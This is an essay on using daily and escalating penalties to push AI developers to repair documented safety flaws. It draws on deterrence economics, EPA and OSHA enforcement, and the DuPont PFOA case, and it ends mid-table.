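# Escalating and accruing penalties as an incentive for AI developers to fix safety flaws

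## How a penalty that grows with time is meant to work

An accruing penalty is a sum of money that grows with each day or week a violation of the law continues. Regulators of pollution, workplace safety, data protection and competition use such penalties against firms that would otherwise put off costly repairs, and legislators and courts have lately begun to apply them to artificial intelligence. A developer may know that a system it has released has a safety flaw, and that fixing it would cost money, slow the product down or drive customers away. If each further day of delay costs more than the developer gains by waiting, the developer should choose to fix the flaw.

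A one-off fine, by contrast, does not depend on how quickly the developer fixes the flaw. If a regulator fines a developer €10 million because its chatbot has been giving dangerous medical advice, the developer owes that amount whether it repairs the chatbot tomorrow or never. The fine may make the developer more careful with its next product, and may deter its competitors. But once the fine is imposed, only the prospect of another one gives the developer a reason to repair the chatbot.

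### Punishment and pressure

An accruing penalty can grow at a constant daily rate. Lawyers and economists call a penalty escalating if its rate rises with the length of the violation or with each repetition. Some statutes make fines accrue daily by treating a breach as a continuing violation, which counts as a new violation each day it lasts, so the ordinary fine is multiplied by the number of days. European Union law uses the term "periodic penalty payment" for a daily or weekly charge meant to force compliance with an order, as distinct from a fine for past conduct.

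That distinction was at issue in the European Court of Justice's *Commission v France* (2005), which arose because France had not carried out an earlier judgment on fisheries controls. According to a summary by InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law, the judges thought a penalty payment was particularly suited to ending a breach that would otherwise tend to persist, while a lump sum rested more on the effects the failure to comply had already had on public and private interests. They ordered France to pay €57,761,250 for each further half-year that it failed to comply fully. According to a press release from the Court, an Advocate General, who advises the judges, had earlier argued that if a daily fine is used alone and starts only after a second judgment, a state can continue the infringement until then.

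American judges draw a similar line when they decide how much procedure a fine for contempt of court requires. In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the US Supreme Court held that punitive contempt fines are criminal and that serious ones require a jury trial. It described civil contempt sanctions as "coercive and avoidable through obedience". A fine that compensates nobody is therefore civil only if the party can avoid it by complying, and the Court gave daily fines as an example.

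Repairing the flaw stops further daily charges but does not ordinarily cancel those already accrued. A firm deciding whether to repair today therefore has to compare future charges with the future gains from delay. The accrued charges are the same whatever it decides, unless the authority has promised to forgive them on repair.

### Repair or pay

Take a documented flaw, meaning a reproducible failure of a deployed AI system that someone has reported to its developer with evidence. Repair means a verified change that ends the violation or brings the failure rate below the required level; workplace law calls it abatement. The developer's choice depends on six quantities:

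- *K*, the cost of repair
- *g*, the daily gain from leaving the flaw in place
- *r*, the daily discount rate
- *f*, the daily penalty
- *p*, the chance that the authority in the end enforces the penalty
- *C*, the cap, the total at which the penalty stops growing

By waiting a day the developer keeps *g*, and it also holds on to the repair money for one more day, which is worth *rK*. Together these make up the economic benefit of a day's delay. Against them stands the expected penalty, *pf*. Delay for a day does not pay if

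*pf* > *g* + *rK*.

Suppose the repair costs €5 million and the flaw earns the developer €50,000 a day. The discount rate is 0.03% a day (roughly 11.6% a year), the daily penalty is €100,000, and the chance of enforcement is 80%. Delaying the repair by a day is then worth €51,500 to the developer but costs it €80,000 in expected penalties, so it should repair at once. Never repairing would also leave it worse off, because that is worth *K* + *g/r*, about €172 million in today's money, but brings expected penalties of *pf/r*, about €267 million.

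Now add a cap of €10 million. The penalty reaches it after 100 days and stops, and from then on the flaw earns €50,000 a day free of charge. Never repairing pays if

*pC* < *K* + *g/r*,

and here the comparison is between €8 million and €172 million. (Strictly the €8 million is a shade less, since the sum builds up over those 100 days.) The developer leaves the flaw alone and treats the penalty as an absorbed cost, one that a firm pays or accepts while the violation continues. The daily rate has not changed at all. It is still well above the value of a day's delay, and it still fails, because the developer can see the day on which it ends.

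With the same developer and the same flaw, other designs come out as follows.

| Penalty | Expected penalties if the firm never repairs | Cheapest course for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| One-off fine of €10 million for past conduct | €8 million, and the same if it repairs | Never repair |
| €100,000 a day, no cap | €267 million | Repair at once |
| €100,000 a day, cap of €10 million | €8 million | Never repair |
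| €50,000 a day, no cap | €133 million | Never repair |
| €50,000 a day for 30 days, then €100,000, no cap | €265 million | Repair after 30 days |

In the row with €50,000 a day and no cap, the total penalty looks large, but the firm still profits from delay. Any fixed rate below €64,375 a day (€51,500 divided by 0.8) makes every day of delay profitable, so a longer delay gives the firm no more reason to fix the flaw. An escalating rate can solve this problem even if nobody outside the firm knows its finances, because the rate will eventually pass the threshold, wherever it lies. However, the flaw stays open for a month in the meantime.

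The example assumes that the flaw would keep earning the firm money forever, but few AI products earn money indefinitely. Over a two-year product life, the saving from never repairing falls to about €38 million and the expected uncapped penalty to about €52 million. The firm therefore still repairs the flaw if the penalty is uncapped, and still does not if it is capped at €10 million. But a developer that plans to withdraw the system within about 170 days is better off paying the daily €100,000 than spending €5 million on a repair.

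Timing also weakens the incentive in other ways. Many laws grant a cure period, which gives a firm time after notice to fix a violation before any penalty is due, and a firm that cares only about money will use all of it. A court may also grant a stay, which suspends the order or the penalty while the court hears a challenge. Even if the penalty keeps accruing, late collection makes it cheaper. If the developer pays each day's €100,000 four years later, without interest, the expected cost of a day's delay falls from €80,000 to about €51,600 in today's money, barely more than the delay is worth.

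### Becker's account of deterrence

This arithmetic rests on a standard theory in economics. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In this account, people offend because their costs and benefits differ from other people's, without needing any special motive. Someone who stands to make *Y* from an offence, and who has a probability *p* of paying a fine *f*, expects utility of *pU*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*U*(*Y*). Raising either *p* or *f* makes the offence less attractive. If the offender is indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, so an 8% chance of paying €1 million deters as well as an 80% chance of paying €100,000.

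Becker mainly wanted to know which mix costs society least. A higher chance of conviction requires more police, judges and juries. A fine costs society almost nothing beyond its collection, because the public receives what the offender loses. So if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. But Becker cautioned that judges and juries may balk at convicting when the punishment is very heavy, and he cited early statistical work on American felonies suggesting that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the punishment. The first concern also applies to daily penalties. A regulator that multiplies *f* by ten cannot assume *p* will stay the same, because the firm has ten times as much to gain from fighting the penalty, and courts may object to the total.

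Part of this tradition fits badly with orders to repair. If a penalty equals the harm an act does, only people who gain more from the act than the harm it does will go ahead, and economists call this an efficient offence. Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, observed that on this reasoning repeat crimes are no worse than repeat purchases of a product. By the same reasoning, a developer that paid every day for leaving a flaw in place would be doing nothing objectionable, and the €50,000 rate in the table, worth €40,000 in expectation, would be correct if the flaw did €40,000 of harm a day. A regulator that has ordered a repair has rejected this view, at least for the violation in question, and has to set the rate by the firm's gain from delay. The harm still affects how urgent the repair is, but not the lowest rate that will bring it about.

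### The day-care experiment

The best-known evidence that people may treat a fine as a purchase comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with the children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres that the researchers had picked at random announced a fine of 10 shekels per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. This was about $2.70, compared with a monthly fee of about $380 and a parking fine of 75 shekels. The other four centres changed nothing. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17.

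Late arrivals rose in all six centres with the fine. They averaged 8 a week per centre before the fine and a little over 16 while it was in force, and they stayed high after it ended, at nearly 19 in the last four weeks. In the four comparison centres, they declined from 10 to about 8.

Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not decide between them on their data. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The parents' contract did not specify any consequence for lateness, so a parent who came late too often might have feared something unpleasant, such as losing the child's place. Once the centre announced a small fine, parents had reason to believe that nothing worse would happen, and withdrawing the fine did not change that belief. The second is that the fine changed a norm, so that parents who had seen lateness as imposing on a teacher's patience came to see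 it as buying a service.

The fine in Gneezy and Rustichini's day-care experiment was flat, so once a parent was ten minutes late, the next half-hour cost nothing more. Gneezy and Rustichini noted that many American centres announce at the start of the year a large fee proportional to the length of the delay, and that few parents there seem to come late, though this was only a casual observation. They also found it easy to suppose that a large enough fine would have kept every parent punctual. The experiment is therefore evidence against small flat fines, but it leaves open how parents would have responded to a fine that grew with the delay.

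Ten centres in one city are weak evidence for a general rule about fines, and later tests have given mixed results. In survey versions of the day-care scenario, respondents have said that a fine would make them more punctual. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid subjects in advance for a task; subjects who then failed to perform it kept the money but left a partner with extra work. When any fine went to the partner, average performance was the same with no fine, a low fine and a fine in proportion to the extra work, because subjects with a social disposition performed less once there was a fine and self-interested subjects performed more. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, so that nobody could see it as compensation, it improved the social subjects' compliance. *Fee vs Fine* reports an experiment in which participants could take money.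 A charge payable before the taking reduced it, whereas an equal charge afterwards had no significant overall effect.

A company that weighs penalties against profits probably resembles the self-interested subjects, for whom the fine worked as an ordinary cost. Regulatory fines also tend to go to the state rather than to the people harmed, and the evidence from Kornhauser and colleagues suggests that this makes them harder to mistake for a price. I think the point about information applies both to fines that are too small and to low caps. Before the authority announces a figure, a firm may fear a ban or a ruinous judgment, and a low figure limits how much it has to fear.

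[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The point about information applies to small fines and low caps alike: before the authority announces a figure, a firm may fear a ban or a ruinous judgment, and a low figure puts an upper limit on that fear."]

### Charging more for repetition

Legislators commonly set higher penalties for repeat offenders, but economists have found the practice hard to justify. Emons (2001), in *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, reached the opposite conclusion. In his model, a person can commit the same offence twice, gains *b* each time, and has total wealth *W* from which to pay both fines. The government wants to deter both offences with the lowest possible chance of detection. Emons showed that it should take all of *W* for the first offence and nothing for the second. Everyone who pays a second fine has already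 paid a first, so the first fine is more likely to be paid, and a euro added to it deters more than a euro added to the second.

With wealth of 100 and a gain of 10, his conditions require a detection rate of 40% if the fines are 25 and then 75, 20% if both fines are 50, and only about 11% if the first fine is 100 and the second is zero. *Penalty Structures and Deterrence in a Two-Stage Model* (Anderson, DeAngelo and colleagues, 2015) provides some laboratory support, finding that falling fines reduced risky behaviour more than rising ones. However, the falling scheme needs a government that will stick to it after a first offence. Emons, in *Subgame Perfect Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, found that a revenue-seeking government would do so only if the gain and the harm are not too large, and that equal fines are otherwise best.

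The result depends on the fixed budget. A large developer can usually pay a first fine many times over, and the legal maximum is more often the binding limit. Müller and Schmitz, in *Overdeterrence of Repeat Offenders When Penalties for First-Time Offenders are Restricted*, showed that when the law restricts first penalties, heavy penalties for repeat offences are typically optimal because they also deter the first offence. Shavell and Polinsky (1996), in *Repeat Offenders and the Theory of Deterrence*, similarly argued that a first conviction is worse for the offender if having a record raises the penalty for the next offence.

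The case for fines that fall with repetition is weaker still if people can offend by accident. Emons (2007), in *Escalating penalties for repeat offenders*, assumed that law-abiding people may commit the offence by mistake, and found that penalties should then rise with repetition if the gain from the offence is large, and fall if it is small. When the gain is large, rising penalties make honesty more attractive because an honest person who slips once pays little. An AI developer is in a similar position, since it may not have chosen the flaw but does choose whether to leave it in place after a documented report.

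A repeat offence can also show that an offender is hard to deter. In Polinsky and Rubinfeld's 1991 model, offenders differ in an illicit gain that the government cannot observe. According to Emons's summary, a repeat offence signals that this gain is high, and a heavier second penalty is then optimal for some values of the model's parameters. Miceli built a simpler version with three types of offender: those whom a low penalty deters, those who need a high one, and those whom no feasible penalty deters. Punishment costs society money, so a high penalty from the start wastes money on offenders it cannot deter. Starting low and raising the penalty for repeat offenders can be better, but only if the money saved exceeds the harm from early offences that a high first penalty would have prevented.

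A regulator can base inspections as well as fines on a firm's record, as in Harrington's model of targeted inspection. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested this model in the laboratory.

Most of this theory concerns separate offences that the authority may or may not detect. An unrepaired flaw differs because the authority already knows about it and the developer decides each day whether to leave it in place. Emons argues for concentrating the punishment on the first offence because a second detection is less likely than a first, but that reason largely disappears here. Miceli's trade-off remains. A rate that starts low and climbs keeps the penalty small for a developer who repairs quickly, and it eventually exceeds even a large gain from delay that the authority cannot see, but users are exposed to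 the flaw in the meantime. If a flaw can do serious harm within days, the rate has to start above the developer's gain from delay.

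## Pollution penalties per day and closer scrutiny of repeat violators

Since the 1970s, the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act have let US courts fine a plant up to a set maximum for each day of each violation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces both laws together with the states and raises the maximums to keep up with inflation. After the EPA (2025) published an increase in January 2025, the law firm Crowell & Moring listed the Clean Water Act maximum as $68,445 a day for each violation, up from $66,712 the year before. At that rate, a factory that breaks two limits in its water permit for 100 days can owe up to $13.7 million.

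For the Clean Air Act, the firm listed daily penalties of $59,114 to $124,426. Courts can impose up to the higher figure. When the EPA imposes a penalty without going to court, the lower figure applies and the total is normally capped at $472,901. A plant fined at that rate reaches the cap on the eighth day of a violation, after which only the prospect of a lawsuit gives it a financial reason to fix the problem quickly.

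Under the fuel regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations, a refiner that fails to meet a limit on a multi-day average has violated it on every day of the averaging period, so penalty days add up faster. Under the Code's *Penalties* section for fuel producers that fail to supply required test data, a producer owes up to $25,000 a day (before adjustment for inflation) plus whatever it saved by the violation.

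### From the legal maximum to a demand

When the EPA negotiates a settlement, it estimates what the violator gained, adds an amount for the seriousness of the violation, and adjusts the result, rather than working down from the maximum penalty. In a training text, NEWMOA (2022), an association of state waste officials in the northeastern United States, defines the gain as the amount by which a party is financially better off because it did not comply on time. This is the same economic benefit of delay as in the repair-or-pay comparison, calculated after the violation.

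The EPA's *Calculation of the Economic Benefit of Noncompliance* restates the agency's policy that any civil penalty should at least recapture the violator's economic benefit from noncompliance. EPA staff usually calculate that benefit with a computer model called BEN. According to the EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models*, BEN requires the dates of violation and compliance, the cost of compliance, the year of that cost estimate, and the date on which the violator will pay the penalty. The payment date matters because the money saved keeps earning a return until the violator pays.

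Suppose a factory should have installed water-treatment equipment that costs $2 million to buy and $200,000 a year to run, and installs it three years late. The factory can earn 8% a year on its money. (BEN also handles taxes and inflation, which this example leaves out.)

- Holding on to the $2 million for three years earns the factory about $519,000.
- It never pays the three years of running costs, which with interest are worth about $649,000.

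The economic benefit is therefore about $1.17 million, or $1,070 per day of delay. The maximum legal penalty for a single violation lasting those 1,095 days is about $75 million, 64 times as much.

The EPA calls the next part of the penalty gravity. According to NEWMOA, it reflects the seriousness of the violation, the actual or potential harm to the environment, and the harm to the regulatory programme. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) explains that, for air pollution, gravity depends on how far the plant exceeded its limit, how toxic the pollutant is, how sensitive the surroundings are and how long the violation lasted. The agency then adjusts for reporting failures, past violations and ability to pay. If it sets gravity at $400,000 in the example and makes no adjustments, it will ask for about $1.57 million in total.

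That would leave the factory worse off than if it had installed the equipment on time, but only because the EPA caught it. A factory that expected less than about a 75% chance of being caught would still gain, on average, by waiting. Recapturing the benefit removes the profit from delay only when detection is certain, so the gravity component has to be much larger than the benefit for violations that are hard to find. Enforcement is more certain once the agency has imposed a fine. Blundell and colleagues cited earlier research that found plants successfully contest fewer than 4% of fines.

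A demand of this kind also covers only past violations. To make a plant finish its repairs, the EPA relies on a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as an order. A typical decree sets a deadline for each piece of work and a daily penalty for missing it. The rate often rises in steps, for example after the 14th and 30th days. Because the parties agree on the rate in advance, the government does not have to prove the harm or seriousness of the violation again for each late day, although it can waive the penalty. The EPA can also issue a compliance order without going to court, a power that landowners challenged in *Sackett v. EPA*.

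### DuPont and the cost of polluting

In 2004 the EPA brought a case against DuPont over PFOA, a chemical the company used to make Teflon at its plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. The agency alleged that from June 1981 to March 2001 DuPont withheld information about substantial risks to health and the environment that companies must report immediately. The EPA could seek up to $25,000 a day for violations before 30 January 1997 and $27,500 a day after that. The maximum penalty for a single violation lasting the whole period would be about $184 million (roughly 5,700 days at the lower rate and 1,500 at the higher one). The Environmental Working Group, a campaign group whose petition had prompted the case, calculated a maximum of $313 million for the EPA's three counts.

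DuPont settled in December 2005, agreeing to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The EPA (2005) called this the largest civil administrative penalty it had obtained under any federal environmental statute. The penalty was about 3% of the campaign group's figure, even though, according to the EPA, the settlement also resolved later allegations and covered eight counts in all. Legal risk may explain part of the gap. According to ENN's *DuPont Rebuts Charges it Failed to Notify Regulators about Chemical Spills*, the company's lawyers argued that changes to the reporting rules between 1991 and 1996 had freed companies from disclosing anything that came to light before 1992. The EPA's lawyers disagreed, but if they had lost on this point, the calculation would have lost most of its days.

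*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) examines whether polluting was profitable for DuPont, using internal documents that lawsuits later made public. It focuses on a May 1984 meeting at the company's headquarters. By then DuPont knew that the chemical PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood, and its employees had just found it in local tap water. The executives could stop using PFOA, keep using it but incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. They thought replacing PFOA would put $100–200 million of annual profit at risk. An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The executives carried on as before, and the company later more than doubled production.

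Shapira and Zingales put the cost of the incinerator at $18.8 million in 1984 money. Against this they set everything DuPont later paid:

- a $200,000 state fine in 1997
- about $107 million in 2005 to settle a class action over drinking water
- about $350 million for the health study and medical monitoring agreed in that settlement
- $16.5 million for the EPA settlement, counting the environmental projects
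- about $670 million in 2017 to settle some 3,500 individual lawsuits

These come to more than $1.1 billion. Discounted to 1984 at the 9.8% interest rate of the time, they were worth about $100 million. A company that cared only about its shareholders would therefore have built the incinerator only if it thought the chance of having to pay was more than 19%.

The discounting is correct. Over 33 years, it reduces the 2017 settlement, by far the largest item, to about $31 million. It reduces the EPA settlement to $2.3 million, so even if DuPont had known in 1984 that it would have to pay the EPA and nobody else, it would have saved money by not building the incinerator. The $18.8 million figure for the incinerator looks a little high, since it is roughly what the incinerator would cost if it ran forever. Counting the running costs only up to 2013, when DuPont stopped using PFOA, gives about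 $15 million and a break-even chance closer to 15%.

Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind, but Shapira and Zingales argue it must have been below 19%, citing how rarely companies reported such risks. When the EPA offered reduced penalties for late reports in 1991, it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined. They also describe four unlikely events behind DuPont's eventual liability. A lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took the case against it; DuPont's own lawyer had written unguarded emails; West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill; and the plaintiffs' lawyers spent settlement money on a health study with 65,000 participants. If the events were independent and each had a 50% chance, the chance of all four was about 6%.

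That last step is weaker than the rest because it gives the probability of only one route to liability, and other lawyers or other evidence might also have led to liability. Some of the four events also made the payments larger without making detection more likely. Shapira and Zingales studied a single company, which they chose because conventional theories of deterrence would make such an established firm, with a reputation to protect, one of the least likely to do serious harm. The case can therefore show how deterrence fails, but not how often. Their estimate of the harm is cautious. It counts only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the most exposed water districts and leaves out environmental damage, yet it comes to $369 million, about 20 times the cost of the incinerator.

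The DuPont case is an imperfect test of an accruing penalty because the daily penalty applied to the company's failure to report, not to its emissions. PFOA was already in use when Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, and the EPA could not restrict such chemicals without evidence of a substantial risk. DuPont had that evidence but had not given it to the EPA, so the penalty accrued in law for almost 20 years while nobody outside the company could demand it. By 2005, at Shapira and Zingales's rates, the money DuPont had saved by not building the incinerator had grown to roughly $100 million, about ten times the EPA penalty. The EPA had no ground for recovering those savings because the violation it could prove was a failure to report.

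Part of this problem goes away when a flaw in an AI system is documented, because someone outside the developer may already have the evidence. But a daily penalty will put pressure on the developer only if that evidence reaches an authority that can act on it, and if the law penalises leaving the flaw in place as well as failing to disclose it.

### Harrington's two groups

Inspections can catch violations that companies do not report, but inspectors are scarce. Economists have long wondered why American plants often comply even though, according to the paper *Regulatory dealing*, the EPA rarely pursues the violations it observes and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation based on how the regulator treats a plant after its first violation.

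In his model, the regulator sorts plants into two groups. It rarely inspects plants in the lenient group and fines them little or nothing. If it catches one of them in violation, it moves that plant to a strict group, where inspections are frequent and fines are high. A plant in the strict group has two reasons to comply. It avoids the fine, and it can return to the lenient group by passing an inspection.

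The second advantage can be worth a lot. Suppose compliance costs a plant $6,000 a quarter and the law caps the fine at $10,000. Each quarter, the regulator inspects 10% of the lenient group and fines nobody in it. It inspects half of the strict group, fines violators the full $10,000, and moves any plant that passes to the lenient group. The expected fine in the strict group is $5,000, which is less than the cost of compliance, so the fine alone wouldn't make a plant comply. However, a plant that discounts the future by 2% a quarter is about $9,900 better off in the lenient group. Complying gives it a 50% chance of moving there by the next quarter, which is worth about $4,800. Adding the $5,000 expected fine it avoids, the plant gains about $9,800 by complying, well above the $6,000 cost, so it complies.

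Over time this plant spends one quarter in six in the strict group, and the regulator inspects it in about 17% of quarters on average. If the regulator instead inspected every plant at that rate and fined every violation $10,000, the expected fine would be only $1,700 and nobody would comply. In the two-group version, the plant never pays a fine, because it breaks the rules only when it is in the group where the fine is zero. Someone reading the records would see low fines and a fair amount of compliance, which is Harrington's answer to the puzzle.

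The weakness is that the plant goes back to violating the rules as soon as it returns to the lenient group. The regulator can keep it compliant for longer by making release harder. If only one passed inspection in five leads to release, the plant still finds compliance worthwhile and spends half its time in the strict group. But if release becomes too unlikely, the plant has little to gain from complying and stops. A regulator that wants a permanent repair has to require more than a passed inspection before releasing the plant.

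Harrington also assumed that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows their costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that his results may not hold when costs differ and the regulator cannot see them. In the laboratory, Cason and Gangadharan found that participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, and they could explain the difference by assuming that people make mistakes in working out their best choice. *Regulatory dealing* offers a rival explanation of the puzzle, in which the EPA tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere. None of these papers could measure how much pollution escalating penalties had prevented, because that requires data on real plants.

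### High-priority violators under the Clean Air Act

The EPA uses a version of the two-group system for air pollution. A plant with an unresolved violation becomes a regular violator, and one with especially serious or repeated violations can become a "high priority violator". Regulators inspect high-priority plants more often, fine them more heavily and set deadlines for resolving their violations. A plant loses high-priority status only when it has resolved every violation, including minor ones that would never have triggered that status.

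Blundell and colleagues give the example of a large oil refinery in Texas that leaked benzene and other organic compounds in 2011 after someone closed a valve that should have stayed open. The leak made it a high-priority violator. The next year it had a small release similar to ones before the leak, but the fine was double because of its new status. More releases and fines followed before the penalties led the refinery to make two investments in pollution control, including a substantial upgrade of its emissions monitoring. It stopped being a high-priority violator in 2013.

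To see how typical this was, Blundell and colleagues collected records on 107,705 plants in seven heavily polluting sectors, including mining and utilities, from 2007 to the third quarter of 2013. In that time, 88% of the plants were never out of compliance, and only about 4% were ever high-priority violators. The averages for a single quarter were as follows.

| Status of plant | Chance of inspection | Average fine | Chance of a new violation | Chance of investing in pollution control |
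|---|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% | Not counted |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| High-priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% | 17.5% |

The average fine is about 13 times higher for high-priority violators than for regular ones, while the damage from their pollution is only about twice as high. These averages cannot show that higher fines cause plants to invest, because high-priority plants also have worse problems to fix. Investment also doesn't always work. One quarter after investing, a high-priority plant had a 49% chance of being back in compliance and a 25% chance of still being a high-priority violator.

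Blundell and colleagues therefore built a model of the plant's decision. They first used the records to estimate how likely a plant with a given history, industry and location was to be inspected or fined. They then assumed that plants know these odds, and that each quarter a plant in violation either invests or waits, whichever costs less in the long run. Finally, they looked for the costs that would make the model's plants invest when the real ones did. For instance, if plants invest quickly to escape small penalties, investment must be cheap for them or the penalties must hurt more than their face value suggests.

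Assuming that all plants have the same costs, Blundell and colleagues estimated that an investment costs a plant as much as a $480,000 fine. Apart from any actual fines and inspections, a quarter as a high-priority violator was as bad for a plant as a $10,900 fine, which is more than the average fine that came with the status. They suggest that the status may damage a plant's reputation and its relations with neighbours. For part of the period, the EPA also kept a watch list of high-priority violators that were slow to resolve their violations, and reporters obtained and published it.

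They measured all these costs in fines, but a dollar of fines may cost a plant more than a dollar once legal fees and publicity are included. In survey data, plants that spent anything on air-pollution equipment spent an average of $1.1 million. That is more than twice the estimate of $480,000, which suggests that each dollar of fines costs a plant at least two dollars.

Blundell and colleagues also estimated a version of their model in which costs differ between plants. For about 96% of plants, an investment was equivalent to between $218,000 and $450,000 in fines. The burden of high-priority status varied proportionally much more. For the largest group, 44% of plants, spending a quarter in that status was equivalent to a fine of about $5,600, while for another 17% it was equivalent to a fine of $38,500.

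### What happens without escalation

With these costs, they could simulate rules that the EPA has never tried. In one simulation the regulator charged regular and high-priority violators the same fine, and collected as much in total as before. High-priority status also lost its own sting. The share of plants in that status rose from 1.3% to 30%, and the regulator had to carry out more than twice as many inspections. In the published version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) report that damage from pollution rose by 164%. Alternatively, the regulator could have kept pollution at its old level without escalation, but only by raising total fines by 519%. (The working paper has 167% and 533%.)

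Plants invested only slightly less often, in 0.47% of quarters instead of 0.54%, so a large overall drop in repairs does not explain the extra pollution. Blundell and colleagues infer that it matters which plants invest, and when. When every plant faces the same fine, those with expensive repairs have no reason to stop delaying them. They stay in violation quarter after quarter, and such persistent violators pollute the most. When fines escalate, plants with cheap repairs can make them early, while those with expensive repairs face rising costs until they make them too.

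The size of the effect is much less certain than the direction. In the working paper, damage per plant and quarter rose from $1.5 million to about $4 million when escalation was removed, but the second figure has a standard error of $1 million. When Blundell and colleagues assumed that all plants have the same costs, removing escalation raised pollution damage by only about 21%. They also lacked detailed pollution data for most of their observations, so they used the average emissions of plants in each status. The simulation removed the burden of the status along with the higher fines, so the 164% increase reflects the effect of the whole system, including publicity. A law that copied the rising fines but left out the status might achieve less.

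Making escalation steeper by doubling fines for high-priority violators would have cut their number by more than a quarter but reduced pollution damage by only about 3%. Blundell and colleagues also tried treating fines as a price, with each plant fined an amount equal to the damage its pollution does. Pollution damage fell by 13%, but average fines were 182 times higher than under the existing system, and there were slightly more high-priority violators. This approach punishes a first violation heavily, which leaves less difference between the penalties for a first and a fifth. If large fines create problems for a regulator, by provoking lawsuits or putting plants out of business, it does better to save them for plants that had a chance to make repairs and didn't.

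The EPA itself has changed the system since. In 2014 it narrowed the criteria for high-priority status and dropped the watch list.

### Effects on other plants

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution from pulp and paper mills and found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two thirds in the following year. The effect on other mills in the state was almost as strong as the effect on the fined mill. They explain this by a change in the regulator's reputation, as managers at other mills learn that the state is serious and raise their estimate of the chance that they will be fined next.

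Violations were rare in this industry, with about 98% of plants within their limits for suspended solids, so a two-thirds fall in the violation rate is a drop of one or two percentage points. Even so, Shimshack and Ward concluded that a small increase in enforcement could produce a surprisingly large improvement in water quality. Earlier studies had looked only at the fined plant, so they may have underestimated the effect of fines. Shimshack and Ward later found that stricter enforcement led even compliant plants to cut their emissions further below the limit.

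This matters when a regulator judges a settlement. A penalty that does not change the penalized firm's behavior may still lead other firms to make repairs, provided they expect the next penalty to be worse for them than the repair. Conversely, if a regulator settles for a few percent of the maximum, other firms seem likely to expect smaller penalties, although Shimshack and Ward did not test this.

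Pressure can also backfire. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study that compares the likelihood of punishment with its severity, notes that managers may have their own reasons to obey the law or cooperate with regulators. It cites research in which explicit threats and coercive enforcement worsened environmental compliance, and warns that money can crowd out managers' own motives, particularly when the sums are small. In a 2014 review, Shimshack described the study of environmental monitoring and enforcement as "both understudied and controversial".

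## Daily penalties for workplace hazards left uncorrected

Under American workplace-safety law, an employer that misses the deadline for fixing a hazard can owe an additional penalty for each day the hazard remains. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency responsible for most private workplaces, calls this violation a failure to abate. It begins only after an inspector has seen the hazard and OSHA has told the employer to remove it, so it resembles an AI developer's failure to fix a documented flaw more closely than DuPont's failure to report does.

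### From the inspection to the daily charge

Suppose an OSHA inspector finds a press without a guard in a metalworking shop with 20 employees. Under the penalty chapter of OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the inspector rates the hazard by how severe an injury it could cause and how likely that injury is. The severity is high because a worker could lose a hand, which is a permanent disability, and the probability is high because people work at the press all day. Those ratings give a starting penalty of $16,550. The shop gets 70% off because it has 25 or fewer employees. It can get another 20% off the remainder if OSHA has never inspected it before, which leaves $3,972.

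The citation lists this penalty and a deadline for fixing the press. The shop has 15 working days to contest the citation, which otherwise becomes a final order. If the shop has tried in good faith to meet the deadline but can't for reasons outside its control, it can petition for a later one. Within ten calendar days after the deadline, it must certify in writing how and when it fixed the press. For a hazard this serious, OSHA generally wants evidence too, such as a photograph of the guard or the invoice for it.

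When an employer sends evidence that it has fixed a hazard, OSHA normally makes no follow-up visit. If nothing arrives, the agency calls, waits another week and then cites the employer for the missing paperwork. The local director may also send an inspector back. Only a visit can lead to the daily penalty, so an employer that sends convincing paperwork is unlikely to face one, even if the hazard remains.

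If an inspector does return and finds the press still unguarded, OSHA can issue a notification of failure to abate, provided the citation is a final order, the deadline has passed, and the shop never corrected the hazard. (If the shop installed a guard and later took it off, OSHA would treat that as a repeat violation.) OSHA then sets a daily penalty based on what the inspector saw on the second visit. The starting figure cannot be lower than in the original citation, and the only discount is for the size of the business, so the shop owes $4,965 a day. OSHA multiplies the daily penalty by the number of calendar days between the deadline and the return visit. If the inspector comes back 21 days after the deadline, the shop owes for 20 days, or $99,300.

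The rules also let the local director reduce the daily amount for partial repairs, for example by 60% if the shop has fixed three of its five unguarded presses. The director can waive the amount entirely if the employer made a good-faith effort to correct the hazard and had an objective, reasonable belief that it had fully done so.

### Rates for delay, repetition and intent

*2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update* (Gilmore, 2026) reports that the current maximum penalties are the same as in 2025. The law ties the yearly increase to the October consumer price index, and a government shutdown prevented officials from producing one for October 2025.

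| Type of violation | Maximum penalty in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Serious | $16,550 |
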